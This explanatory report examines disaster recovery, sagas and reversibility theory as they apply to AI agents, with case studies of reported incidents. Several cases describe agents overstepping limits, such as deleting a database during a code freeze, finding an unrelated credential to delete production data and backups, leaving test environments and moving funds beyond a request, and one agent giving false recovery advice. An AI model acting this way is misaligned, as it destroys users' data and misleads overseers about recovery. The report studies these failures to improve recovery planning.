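# Rollback and recovery for AI agents with persistent effects

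## What do backup and disaster recovery promise, and what do they assume?

Disaster recovery is the practice of restoring computer systems and their data after an event such as a disk failure, a fire or an attack. It began in the 1970s, when managers of computer centres noticed how much their organisations had come to depend on a single mainframe. Staff copied the data to tape, kept the tapes in another building, and loaded them onto a second machine if the first one failed. Most recovery plans still assume that a good earlier state exists somewhere and that the organisation can go back to it.

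AI agents make that idea harder to apply. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. By the time someone notices that an agent has gone wrong, it may have paid out money, written to customers, stored mistakes in its own notes and supplied training data for another model. These are persistent effects, meaning changes that remain after the agent stops. How much of classic disaster recovery applies to them depends on what its terms mean, which the standards define fairly exactly.

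### The terms

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the main definitions and template plans for the United States government. Private companies may use it too. The international counterpart is *Security and resilience* (2025), the vocabulary numbered ISO 22300, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

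Business continuity is the broadest of these terms. ISO defines it as an organisation's capability to keep delivering products and services during a disruption, within an acceptable time and at a predefined capacity. A payroll office that writes cheques by hand while its server is down has business continuity.

Swanson and colleagues use "disaster recovery plan" only for major, usually physical, disruptions that force an organisation to move its systems to another site. They call a plan for restoring a single system, wherever it runs, an information system contingency plan. In everyday usage, "disaster recovery" covers both. That broader sense is the relevant one for agents, because an agent's mistake, such as overpaying a customer, doesn't require moving systems to another site.

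A backup is a copy of files and programs made for recovery. A full backup copies everything, while an incremental backup copies only what has changed since the last backup of any kind. Incremental backups save space, but restoring from them requires the last full backup and every incremental one made since. If technicians made a full backup three days ago and an incremental one each day since, they need all four.

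Loading a backup restores the data to its state when the backup was made. Point-in-time restore is more precise because the database also logs every change. An administrator can load the backup and replay the log up to a chosen moment, such as 10:59 if someone ran a destructive command at 11:00. Both methods are forms of rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier saved state. The saved copy is called a checkpoint.

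In failover, a second system with its own copy of the data takes over from the first, and nothing is restored to an earlier state. Swanson and colleagues give the examples of mirroring operations at an alternate site and copying the data across at regular intervals. Failover protects well against losing a machine but poorly against bad data, because wrong entries are copied to the mirror along with right ones.

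### Three limits, and a server that fails

Planners state their recovery goals as three numbers. The maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is the total time that the owner of a business process will accept it being down. ISO has nearly the same concept, called the "maximum tolerable period of disruption". The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time a service may be down before it must work again, which ISO defines as working at a specified minimum capacity. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the longest span of recent data that may be lost, measured back from the failure. Both standards define the RPO as a point in time, but planners write it as a number of hours and usually use it to set how often backups run.

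The RTO has to be shorter than the MTD. Once the server is running again, people still have to redo the lost work and clear the backlog. If that takes a time W, the plan holds only when

RTO + W ≤ MTD.

The RPO is not part of this sum because it limits lost data, not lost time. However, the more data the failure destroys, the longer W becomes.

Swanson and colleagues give the example of a process that pays suppliers' invoices, with a maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) of 72 hours, a recovery time objective (RTO) of 48 hours and a recovery point objective (RPO) of 12 hours. If the company backs up its invoice server at midnight and noon, and the disk fails at 10:00 a.m., it loses the ten hours of data entered since midnight. That is within the 12-hour RPO, but if the disk failed at 11:59 a.m., the company would lose almost 12 hours of data.

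The server must work again by 10:00 on Thursday. The technicians fit a new disk, load the midnight copy and have the system running by 16:00 on Wednesday, 30 hours after the failure. Clerks then have 42 hours to re-enter the missing invoices from the suppliers' emails and work through the backlog before 10:00 on Friday, the company's stated limit for the outage.

Tighter limits cost more. A mirrored system, for example, is faster than tape but more expensive. The guide recommends looking for the point where the cost of the disruption and the cost of the recovery balance. Copying every change as it happens can push the RPO close to zero, but the RTO stays above zero because somebody still has to load and check the data.

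### Five assumptions

The invoice server recovered because it met five conditions. Some appear explicitly in the NIST guide's templates, and the others follow from how the guide's procedures work.

*The damage lies inside a system that the organisation owns.* The technicians could replace the disk and overwrite the database without asking anybody. The guide says a plan should also list every outside system that exchanges data with the failed one, with a contact person for each, so that the recovery team can notify those the failure may affect. But the team cannot restore those outside systems itself, so it could tell a bank about the failure but not restore the bank's ledger from a backup.

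*A clean earlier copy exists.* The guide's template for systems of moderate importance assumes that current backups are intact and available at the offsite store. Elsewhere the guide goes further and asks staff to restore from the latest backup they know to be secure. But its checks on restored data mainly establish that the data are complete and up to date with the last backup. The guide also suggests protecting backups with digital signatures, which reveal tampering after the copy was made but not an entry that was already wrong when a legitimate program wrote it.

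*The plan assumes that somebody notices the fault soon.* Clerks notice a dead server quickly because they cannot log in. The guide defines a disruption as an unplanned event that leaves an information system inoperable for a time, and staff activate the plan when they expect the outage to outlast the RTO. A system that keeps running but produces wrong results does not meet this condition for activating the plan.

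The international definitions are less settled on whether a disruption includes wrong results. Under ISO's *Security and resilience* (2019), the business continuity standard numbered ISO 22301, a disruption is any unplanned negative deviation from the expected delivery of products and services, which plainly includes wrong results. The 2025 ISO vocabulary defines it as an event that "interrupts normal functions, operations or processes", which could be read to include or exclude a process that keeps running but works badly.

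The detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery, and it can make a recovery plan fail even when every backup runs on schedule. Suppose that the disk had not failed, but a bug had garbled invoices from 09:00 on Monday until a clerk noticed at 10:00 on Tuesday. The copies made at 12:00 on Monday and 00:00 on Tuesday would both contain garbled invoices. The last clean copy would be from 00:00 on Monday, so restoring it would lose 34 hours of entries, including good ones. That is nearly three times what an RPO of 12 hours allows.

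*A restarted program behaves as it did before.* Given the same data and input, invoice software calculates the same total on Wednesday as it did on Monday. The guide's tests of a restored system, which consist of logging in, running a report or a transaction, and checking the result, rely on this consistency. One successful run is decent evidence that such a program works, but much weaker evidence that a language model does, because a model can respond differently to the same request.

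*The restored part can be separated from the rest.* The guide tells teams to restore components in order of priority, critical servers before printers, which works when each component is consistent by itself. If the payroll system had already copied figures from the invoice database, rolling back only the invoices would leave the two inconsistent.

Ordinary business software breaks these assumptions too. An invoice server sends payments to suppliers, and restoring a backup can't retrieve a mistaken one. Companies handle such cases by compensation, a new action that offsets one they cannot undo, such as asking for the money back. The NIST guide also assigns attacks to a separate document, the cyber incident response plan, which covers unauthorised changes to data. The classic framework has therefore always had exceptions and procedures for them, but with agents the exceptions are close to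 being the normal case. The separate plan for attacks is also a poor fit for agents, because a faulty agent may make only changes it had permission to make.

### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot make a payment on its own. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input (its context), carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and keeps the agent's state between steps.

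Such a request is called a tool call. The model writes the equivalent of "refund $25 on this order" in a fixed format. The harness recognises the format, passes the request to the payment system and adds the reply to the context. The model then continues. A single task may take dozens of these rounds.

The context normally lasts no longer than the task. Many harnesses therefore give the agent a memory by saving notes in a file or database and putting them back into the context when a later task seems to need them. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, don't change during this use, so the notes hold everything the agent carries over between tasks.

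An agent's effects can persist in three places outside the databases that conventional backups cover. The first is the world beyond the agent's own software, where it can cause external effects on systems or people, such as a payment or a sent email. The second is the agent's memory, where a wrong note can keep affecting its work long after the task that produced it. The third is other models. Companies train models on records of what their agents did, and training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can carry a fault into a system the original agent never touched.

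### An invented example: the refund agent

In a hypothetical case, an online shop has an agent that handles 100 refunds an hour. A fault starts at 09:00 and staff find it at 15:00, a detection delay of six hours. In that time the agent has made 600 refunds. Of these, 540 are correct and 60 are too high by $40 each, a total overpayment of $2,400. All 600 customers have received an email about their refund.

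The agent has also written wrong notes into its memory. At noon, three hours into the fault, a scheduled job trained a smaller model on the morning's transcripts, the full records of what the agent read and did. If the errors fell evenly across the day, about 30 of the 60 bad refunds were in those transcripts. The shop takes a snapshot of its company database every hour, and the one from 09:00, taken just before the first bad refund, is clean.

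| Place | What is there at 15:00 |
|---|---|
| Customers' accounts | 600 refunds, 60 of them $40 too high |
| Customers' inboxes | 600 emails |
| The agent's memory | Wrong notes |
| The smaller model | Training on the morning's transcripts, errors included |
| The company database | Records of all 600 refunds, with hourly snapshots |

The shop is well prepared by the usual measures. Its hourly snapshots satisfy an RPO of one hour, and the RTO never applied because the agent was never down. But restoring the 09:00 snapshot would remove the 540 correct entries from the database along with the 60 wrong ones. The $2,400 would still be in the customers' accounts, and the restored database would have no record that the shop had paid it.

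## What happened when deployed agents did damage and people tried to recover?

Most publicly reported incidents are simpler than the invented refund agent's, which involved payments and emails. An agent with access to a database or a disk deleted something, and its user soon noticed and looked for a copy. Backups exist for this kind of damage, so these cases test classic recovery under fairly favourable conditions. The evidence is uneven, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts of one incident, while everything known about each of some others comes from a single Reddit post.

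### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days using the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a press article that a University of Alicante blog reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing more, but when he came back it had erased the database.

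The agent also gave Lemkin false information about recovery. According to Lemkin, as quoted by LatestLY, it wrote that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that it "had destroyed all database versions". Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented database rollback in its quick-start guide. A Replit rollback returns the whole project, including the database, to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything done since.

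The copy was intact, so the main obstacle to recovering Lemkin's data was the agent's wrong advice. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had made up its answer or didn't know which recovery options existed. Either is plausible, because a language model can make confident claims about a product's features with nothing in its context to support them. The agent's later explanation for the deletion, quoted by Tom's Hardware, was that it "panicked instead of thinking". This deserves the same caution, since it came from the system that had just been wrong about the rollback.

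eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the data was back. Replit then automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without exposing live code to it.

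### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane, is the fullest account published by any victim of these incidents. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test copy of the system, the agent ran into login details that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

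To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single delete request. The volume held the live production database that customers depended on. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept each volume's backups on the volume itself, so those were deleted too, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

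The deletion happened on the afternoon of Friday 24 April. On Saturday morning the rental companies had people at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild three months of bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories from Stripe, a payment processor. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything else. In Crane's post, the 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer, though news reports have since given it as the length of the outage.

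On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, described the restoration as apparently complete. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up any. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. As with Replit, the person who needed the data had reason to believe that there was no good copy, although there was.

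PocketOS therefore recovered twice. The old copy had restored service by the time Crane wrote his post, but three months of data were missing. The off-site backups restored everything, as far as Railway has reported, but only after about three days. In the meantime, recent customers had no account in the restored database but still existed in Stripe, which kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. The full recovery presumably fixed most of that problem but created the smaller one of merging the bookings rebuilt over the weekend with the recovered originals, a step Abdelwahab does not describe.

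The weekend's rebuilding relied on records of payments, calendar entries and emails, which survived because they were all outside PocketOS's own database. Payments, calendar entries and emails are also hard to take back for the same reason.

The agent used a Railway token, according to both Crane and Abdelwahab, who were in a position to know. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, mistakenly describes it as a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and he writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that Railway had narrower tokens but that its process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. They agree that a token made for a minor job could delete live data.

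Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, which was a separate company's product running Anthropic's model. Sources also disagree about the final loss. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in the AI incident tracker run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), records "significant data loss", which was a fair description until the day of the recovery. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report from the security company Cyera, still stated that some recent data was permanently lost. The statements from Crane and Railway are better evidence of the final loss.

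### A live database used as scratch space, July 2026

The next case comes only from one developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. While reworking the comparison pages of a personal website, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

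The agent was using Prisma, a tool that records every change to a database's structure in a series of files. To check those files, Prisma replays them in a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it wipes first. The agent ran this check but mistakenly gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma wiped the live database, as it would any shadow database, and began to rebuild the structure from an outdated set of files.

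The reset affected all 22 tables. Almost 130 entries about software tools disappeared, along with users, reviews and likes. The tables for blog posts and access keys were lost entirely because the old files did not include them. The episode took about ten minutes. The agent then stopped and wrote that it had destroyed the database, was to blame and had to tell the developer immediately.

Backups covered only part of the data. The developer could recover most of the rest from copies that happened to survive elsewhere, but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. Antipov does not list which data was never recovered.

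### Cases with thinner or disputed evidence

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes that the developer later removed the post, so the claim depends on one person's withdrawn report. Two reports from July 2026 about OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol also come from the affected users. A Brazilian developer wrote that it had deleted an entire production database, and the investor Matt Shumer wrote that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Shumer supported his claim with a screenshot of the model's message about the loss.

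The most widely reported case of autumn 2026 probably did not involve an AI agent. In October, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (Euronews, 2026) repeated the newspaper's report that hundreds of days of work were lost.

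TV4, the channel that broadcasts the show, investigated and blamed human error. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, compares this account with the claim from anonymous sources that an AI agent deleted the season, and Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports TV4's denial. A named executive speaking for an investigation is more credible than anonymous sources, though TV4 has published little detail. In both accounts, the edit could not be recovered. Mia Lindqvist, the channel's programme director, said the backup had not worked. The raw footage survived, so the editors are cutting the season again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November 2026 to 2027.

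In a smaller case from November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them through Dropbox, according to *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Baude told the story himself as a warning to others.

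### Where the surviving copies were

| Incident | What disappeared | What survived | Lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Database of business contacts | Replit's own checkpoints | Nothing reported |
| PocketOS | Live database and the backups on its volume | A three-month-old copy and Railway's off-site backups | Nothing, according to Railway |
| Claude Opus 5 | Contents of 22 tables | Partial backups and scattered copies | Some content, not itemised |
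| *The Challenge Sverige* (probably human error) | Finished edit | Raw footage | The editing work |
| Baude's files | Syllabus and lecture notes | Copies at Dropbox | Nothing reported |

Recovery depended more on whether backups were isolated from the original than on how many there were. PocketOS had backups, but the request that deleted its data deleted them too. Crane described such a backup as "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". To be isolated from an agent, a backup must be one that no credential within the agent's reach can delete. Railway's disaster backups met that standard, although Railway had made them to protect against hardware failures and natural disasters.

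People also have to know that the copy exists. Lemkin and Crane each lost time, or nearly lost data, because they were given wrong information. Lemkin's came from the agent, and Crane's came from the hosting company, whose interface hid the backups and whose staff had no answer for more than a day. A recovery plan can prevent this with little effort by listing in advance where every copy is and who can restore it, so that nobody has to ask the agent.

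An agent that carries out the recovery can cause further damage. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, a May 2026 post on Railway's forum, the customer siriuswitje (2026) reported that Railway's own AI agent, while trying to repair a database after an earlier incident, had attached a new, empty volume in place of the original, which held 433 mebibytes of data. The customer asked Railway to confirm that the original still existed. This is only one user's account, but it describes a failure that a backup schedule doesn't address.

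### How common are such incidents?

Halamish and Tokarev made the largest public count. They collected 7,246 reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, safety research, the security press and discussion threads. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, and the headline figure counts 188 of them.

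The report defines the 188 incidents in two ways, so it is not entirely clear what they are. In one place they are incidents in which autonomous systems harmed an organisation directly with no outside attacker, and in another they are cases that involved companies' production environments. The report's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but the report doesn't say so.

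There are other reasons to be cautious about the report's count. The report lists three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000, so it may have counted one story more than once. It includes driverless taxis that froze in traffic, which are not agents in the sense of a language model with tools. Its error about PocketOS shows that a case can stay in the count with an outdated outcome. Cyera also sells security products, including Agent Guardian, which is for controlling AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in a large number.

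Even a complete count of incidents would not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many tasks agents carried out over the same period. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Greater use alone could explain the rise, as could greater press interest, even if no agent became less reliable. The count also misses some incidents, because companies have little reason to publicise mistakes they have quietly repaired.

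Halamish and Tokarev class 137 incidents as real-world damage. Of these, 65 were deletions, 30 were disruptions to services or physical systems, 23 were "silent integrity failures", such as invented records that passed for real data, and 19 were financial losses. If these proportions are roughly right, deletions, the best-known kind, make up less than half of damaging incidents.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

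In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had left test environments and entered systems belonging to others, according to a December Reuters report on planned European investigations. OpenAI's July disclosure concerned Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). Schuett's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026) describes that intrusion as accidental, but the affected organisation has much the same work to do either way. It needs prompt notice, because it may not know that it has anything to repair until it is told. It also needs the agent's full log from the developer, including the times of entry, the accounts used and the data read or changed. It can then replace exposed passwords and keys, check its data back to the moment of entry and decide whether to notify its own customers. The developer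 cannot restore a system it doesn't own, and neither side can undo the reading of confidential data.

### Were these just ordinary failures?

A sceptic can reasonably argue that AI has little to do with most of these incidents, since a careless employee could have caused the same damage. Companies have always lost data because somebody had more access than the job required and nobody had tested the backups. On this view, the remedy is to limit access and test backups, as administrators have recommended for decades.

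The argument accounts well for several of the incidents. If TV4 is right about *The Challenge Sverige*, a person deleted the edit and the backup failed, causing the same loss that *Aftonbladet*'s sources had blamed on an agent. The Prisma accident was possible only because the assistant had full rights to a live database. Antipov's advice, which includes a separate test database, read-only access by default and human confirmation before destructive commands, would apply equally to a new employee. Willison (2025) reproduces another example, in which Claude Code wiped most of a Mac by adding the symbol for the user's home directory to a delete command, a mistake people also make when typing commands themselves.

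A delete command runs equally fast whether an agent or a person issues it, so speed does not distinguish agents from people either. Ordinary software can also do great damage in minutes, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

In the PocketOS case, a narrower token, a backup on another disk or a delay before deletion would also each have prevented most of the harm. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to those requests, an ordinary fix that protects against careless deletions by people or agents.

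Access rights explain how the agent could delete the volume, but not why it tried. An employee who met a login error in a minor test task would normally ask for the right password. The agent instead searched unrelated files for another credential and used it to delete the volume, which looks more like misconduct than carelessness. Employers guard against misconduct with measures such as references and the threat of dismissal, which don't carry over to agents. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. Crane treats this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion because the agent generated it afterward.

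Abdelwahab argues that agents differ from people in two ways. A person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift. A person who notices a mistake also tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. His company's system accepted the request, so he has an interest in this argument. His point about drift fits PocketOS well. The evidence on stopping is mixed. The forum post about the empty volume supports him, but Claude Opus 5 stopped within minutes and reported the damage without being asked.

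The Replit incident is a harder case for the sceptic. The agent had too much access, but the backup did not fail. The danger came afterwards, when the agent gave false advice about the backup. Employees can be wrong about backups too, but a company usually has somebody else to ask. Lemkin had built the whole application with the agent, so the closest thing he had to a technician was the agent that had caused the damage.

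The argument does not apply to the agents that left their test environments, because nobody had given them access to the systems they entered. Better backups also do little to repair much of the damage that isn't deletion. In one case in Cyera's collection, a user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved nearly the whole balance, about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked currency, into a different trading account. Tighter permissions might have stopped the transfer, but restoring the user's computer from a backup would not have reversed it.

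## Which actions of an agent can be undone?

Backups can't retrieve payments or sent emails, so engineers sort an action's effects by whether someone can remove or offset them afterwards. An effect is *reversible* if someone can remove it completely, as when a user moves a file back to its old folder. It is *compensatable* if nobody can remove it but a new action can offset it, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. It is *irreversible* if no action can remove it or adequately offset it, as when a stranger has read a confidential record. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for how agents recover from faults, sorts the effects of tools into the same three classes.

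### Gray's "real" actions

The distinction comes from databases. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. For example, if a bank moves money between two accounts, its database must never keep the withdrawal without the deposit. Until the transaction commits, which makes its changes final, the system can abandon it and restore the old values from a log.

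Gray sorts actions by what the system must do when it abandons a transaction. *Unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can and must undo *protected* actions, such as ordinary changes to a database. Nobody can undo *real* actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings. A log therefore lets the system reverse its protected actions but not its real ones.

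Under Gray's rule for real actions, the system records what it intends to do and does it only after the transaction commits. Some newer systems hold back agents' actions in a similar way, but an agent often needs the result of one action to choose the next. If its next step depends on whether a supplier accepts an order, it can't wait until the end of the task to place the order.

Gray also counts committing a transaction as a real action, although a later transaction can offset its effects. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone pays the difference and leaves the first payment on record. Gray calls this a compensating transaction and compares it to bookkeeping, where accountants correct a wrong entry by adding another and never alter the original. His real actions therefore include both irreversible effects and effects we would now call compensatable.

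### A saga, step by step

Gray gives a travel agent's work as an example of a job that doesn't fit his model. The agent books a flight, a car and a hotel with separate companies, perhaps over several days. Once the airline has accepted the booking, the agent can't abandon it and has to cancel it. Gray proposed recording, for each completed step, the name and details of the action that would compensate for it.

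In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this idea under the name *saga*. A saga divides a long job into short transactions T1, T2, T3 and so on, each with a compensating action C1, C2, C3. If T3 fails, the system runs C2 and then C1. Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of later versions, give the example of an online bookshop:

1. The shop checks that a book is in stock and lowers the stock count. The system stores the compensation for this step, which is to raise the count again and email the customer that the order has failed.
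2. The warehouse packs the book while the payment system charges the customer. As each task finishes, the system stores its compensation: unpacking for the first, a refund for the second.
3. The shop tries to book a courier, and the booking fails.
4. The system starts the refund and the unpacking at the same time, because the original tasks also ran at the same time.
5. When both are complete, the system raises the stock count and sends the email.

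The order of the steps matters, because raising the count before anyone has unpacked the book would make the stock figures wrong. The system stores a compensation only after a step is complete, so a step that fails halfway needs separate handling. Even if everything works, the customer ends up with a charge, a refund and an email, so compensation does not fully restore the original state.

Some steps have no useful compensation. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the "pivot transaction". Every step after the pivot must be safe to repeat until it succeeds. In the bookshop, the pivot might be the moment the courier drives away. Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Compensating Action* advises leaving the hardest action to revert until last, when the fewest remaining steps can fail.

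A compensating action can itself fail. Suppose the bookshop's refund request gets no reply. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* recommends that the system record the compensation's progress, so that it can resume from there, and that each step be safe to repeat. If the retries keep failing, the system sets the request aside and alerts a person. Until that person responds, the shop may have both the book and the customer's money. Gray's last resort was a message reading "Help, I can't handle this", and Colombo and Pace's bookshop also falls back on a human operator.

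Retrying doesn't help when there is nothing left to recover. When a bank reverses a mistaken credit, the account holder may have already withdrawn the money. The bank can overdraw the account or try to collect the debt, but Enterprise Integration Patterns notes that banks write off some of these losses. Sah and colleagues list a fault during compensation as a separate point of failure, though their experiments cover only faults at earlier points.

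Sagas can also leave an agent's mistakes uncorrected, because a saga starts compensating only when a step fails. If an agent overpays, the payment system accepts the payment and reports success. In the basic scheme that Colombo and Pace describe, the system discards its stored compensations once the whole saga has succeeded, so the instructions for offsetting the overpayment are gone by the time anyone notices it. Some variants keep the compensations after completion. A company that runs agents needs one of these variants, and it needs to keep the compensations for longer than it usually takes to detect a mistake.

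### Reversibility in planning theory

Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, have a stricter definition. In Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, a state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action *a* removes some facts and adds others, which produces a new state *a*(*s*). The action is uniformly reversible over a set of states *S* if one sequence of actions π, the reverse plan, always leads back to the start:

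π(*a*(*s*)) = *s* for every state *s* in *S* where the action can run.

Whether an action is reversible depends on the choice of *S*. Deleting a file is reversible over the states in which a backup exists, but not over all states. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case in which an agent was wrong about the state. A user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and destroyed the files one by one as it tried to move them there. Moving a file is normally easy to reverse, but these moves were not. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in a folder that didn't exist.

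A program can't always work out an action's class either. Faber and colleagues report that deciding whether a reverse plan exists for all states is NP-complete even when the plan must be fairly short, so no known method is fast in every case. For general action templates, such as "refund any order", Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some of the questions are undecidable, so no program can answer them in every case.

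The planning definition of reversibility is too weak for the people an action affects. If the formal state consists only of a database's contents, the PocketOS deletion was reversible, because the hosting company recovered the data. But the definition doesn't account for the three-day delay, its cost, or what the car rental companies and their customers went through in the meantime.

The same definition is too strict for a business. When a bank reverses a transfer, the account shows two entries instead of none, so its state is not exactly what it was before. But the balance is correct, and that is what the bank cares about. Enterprise Integration Patterns says compensation is often "defined by the business and not a mathematical equation". An auditor would object to perfect restoration, because it would erase the evidence of the mistake.

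*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds cost to the definition of reversibility. It distinguishes weak reversal, where some route back exists from every possible outcome, from strong reversal, where a policy guarantees the return. The weak budget is the cost of the lowest-cost route back from the least favourable outcome. The strong budget is the maximum possible cost of the guaranteed return.

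Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. The agent can always undo adding an item to the cart for 1, so the weak and strong budgets for that action are both 1. To undo placing an order that has not shipped, the agent cancels the order, searches for the item and adds it to the cart again, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12. But the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it, which forces another search. The weak budget for placing an order is therefore 12, while the strong budget has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking an action with no acceptable strong budget.

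Asking before placing an order is sensible, but the model's justification for it is odd. The cost is unlimited only because the model's definition of "undone" requires the item to be back in the cart. A customer who returns a pair of shoes usually wants a refund and would consider the order undone after the return.

### Ownership, time, reliance and disclosure

Outside a planning model, whether an action can be undone may change after the agent has taken it. It depends on who owns the altered state, how much time has passed, what other people have done because they relied on the action's effect, and whether anyone has learned information from it.

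Deleting a file and sending a payment differ mainly in who owns what was changed. A company can restore its own file from its own backup without anyone else's permission. A merchant can usually cancel a card payment before it settles, and the charge may never appear on the customer's statement. After settlement, the money has moved between banks, so the merchant has to issue a refund, which is a second payment.

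Reversing a bank transfer requires the other side's cooperation. The European Payments Council's rules for ordinary SEPA transfers, the standard euro transfers in Europe, let the sender's bank recall a duplicate payment or one caused by a technical error within ten banking business days. If the customer entered the wrong amount or account number, the bank has up to 13 months to ask for the money back, but the recipient has to agree. The recipient's bank then has 15 banking business days to accept or refuse. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the mistake is therefore compensatable if the supplier is honest and solvent, but may be irreversible otherwise.

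Securities trades have much shorter time limits for cancellation, because other traders rely on them almost at once. A buyer may resell the shares within seconds, and cancelling the first trade would leave that buyer owing shares it no longer has. On US stock exchanges, a firm normally has 30 minutes to ask the exchange to cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, and the exchange does so only if the price was far out of line with the market. Buying the wrong number of shares at a normal price doesn't qualify. When faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent a large number of unintended orders in August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight had to sell the rest of what it had bought, and it lost more than $460 million.

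Disclosure is the hardest effect to offset, because nobody can make a person forget. A company that controls the mail server can delete an internal email before the recipient opens it, but as Vanlightly points out, once they have read it, they can't unread it. If the email contained a mistake, a correction mostly solves the problem, much as a company can phone a customer and ask them to ignore a letter already in the post. But a correction can't restore another customer's privacy if the email revealed their medical details. Publication has the same problem on a larger scale, because search engines, archives and readers may have kept copies of a web page that the publisher takes down.

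A leaked credential, such as a password or an access token, is a partial exception. The owner can't make it secret again but can cancel it and issue a new one, often within minutes, so the leaked one no longer works. Each action someone took with it before then has to be classified separately.

### POLAR, a check before the action

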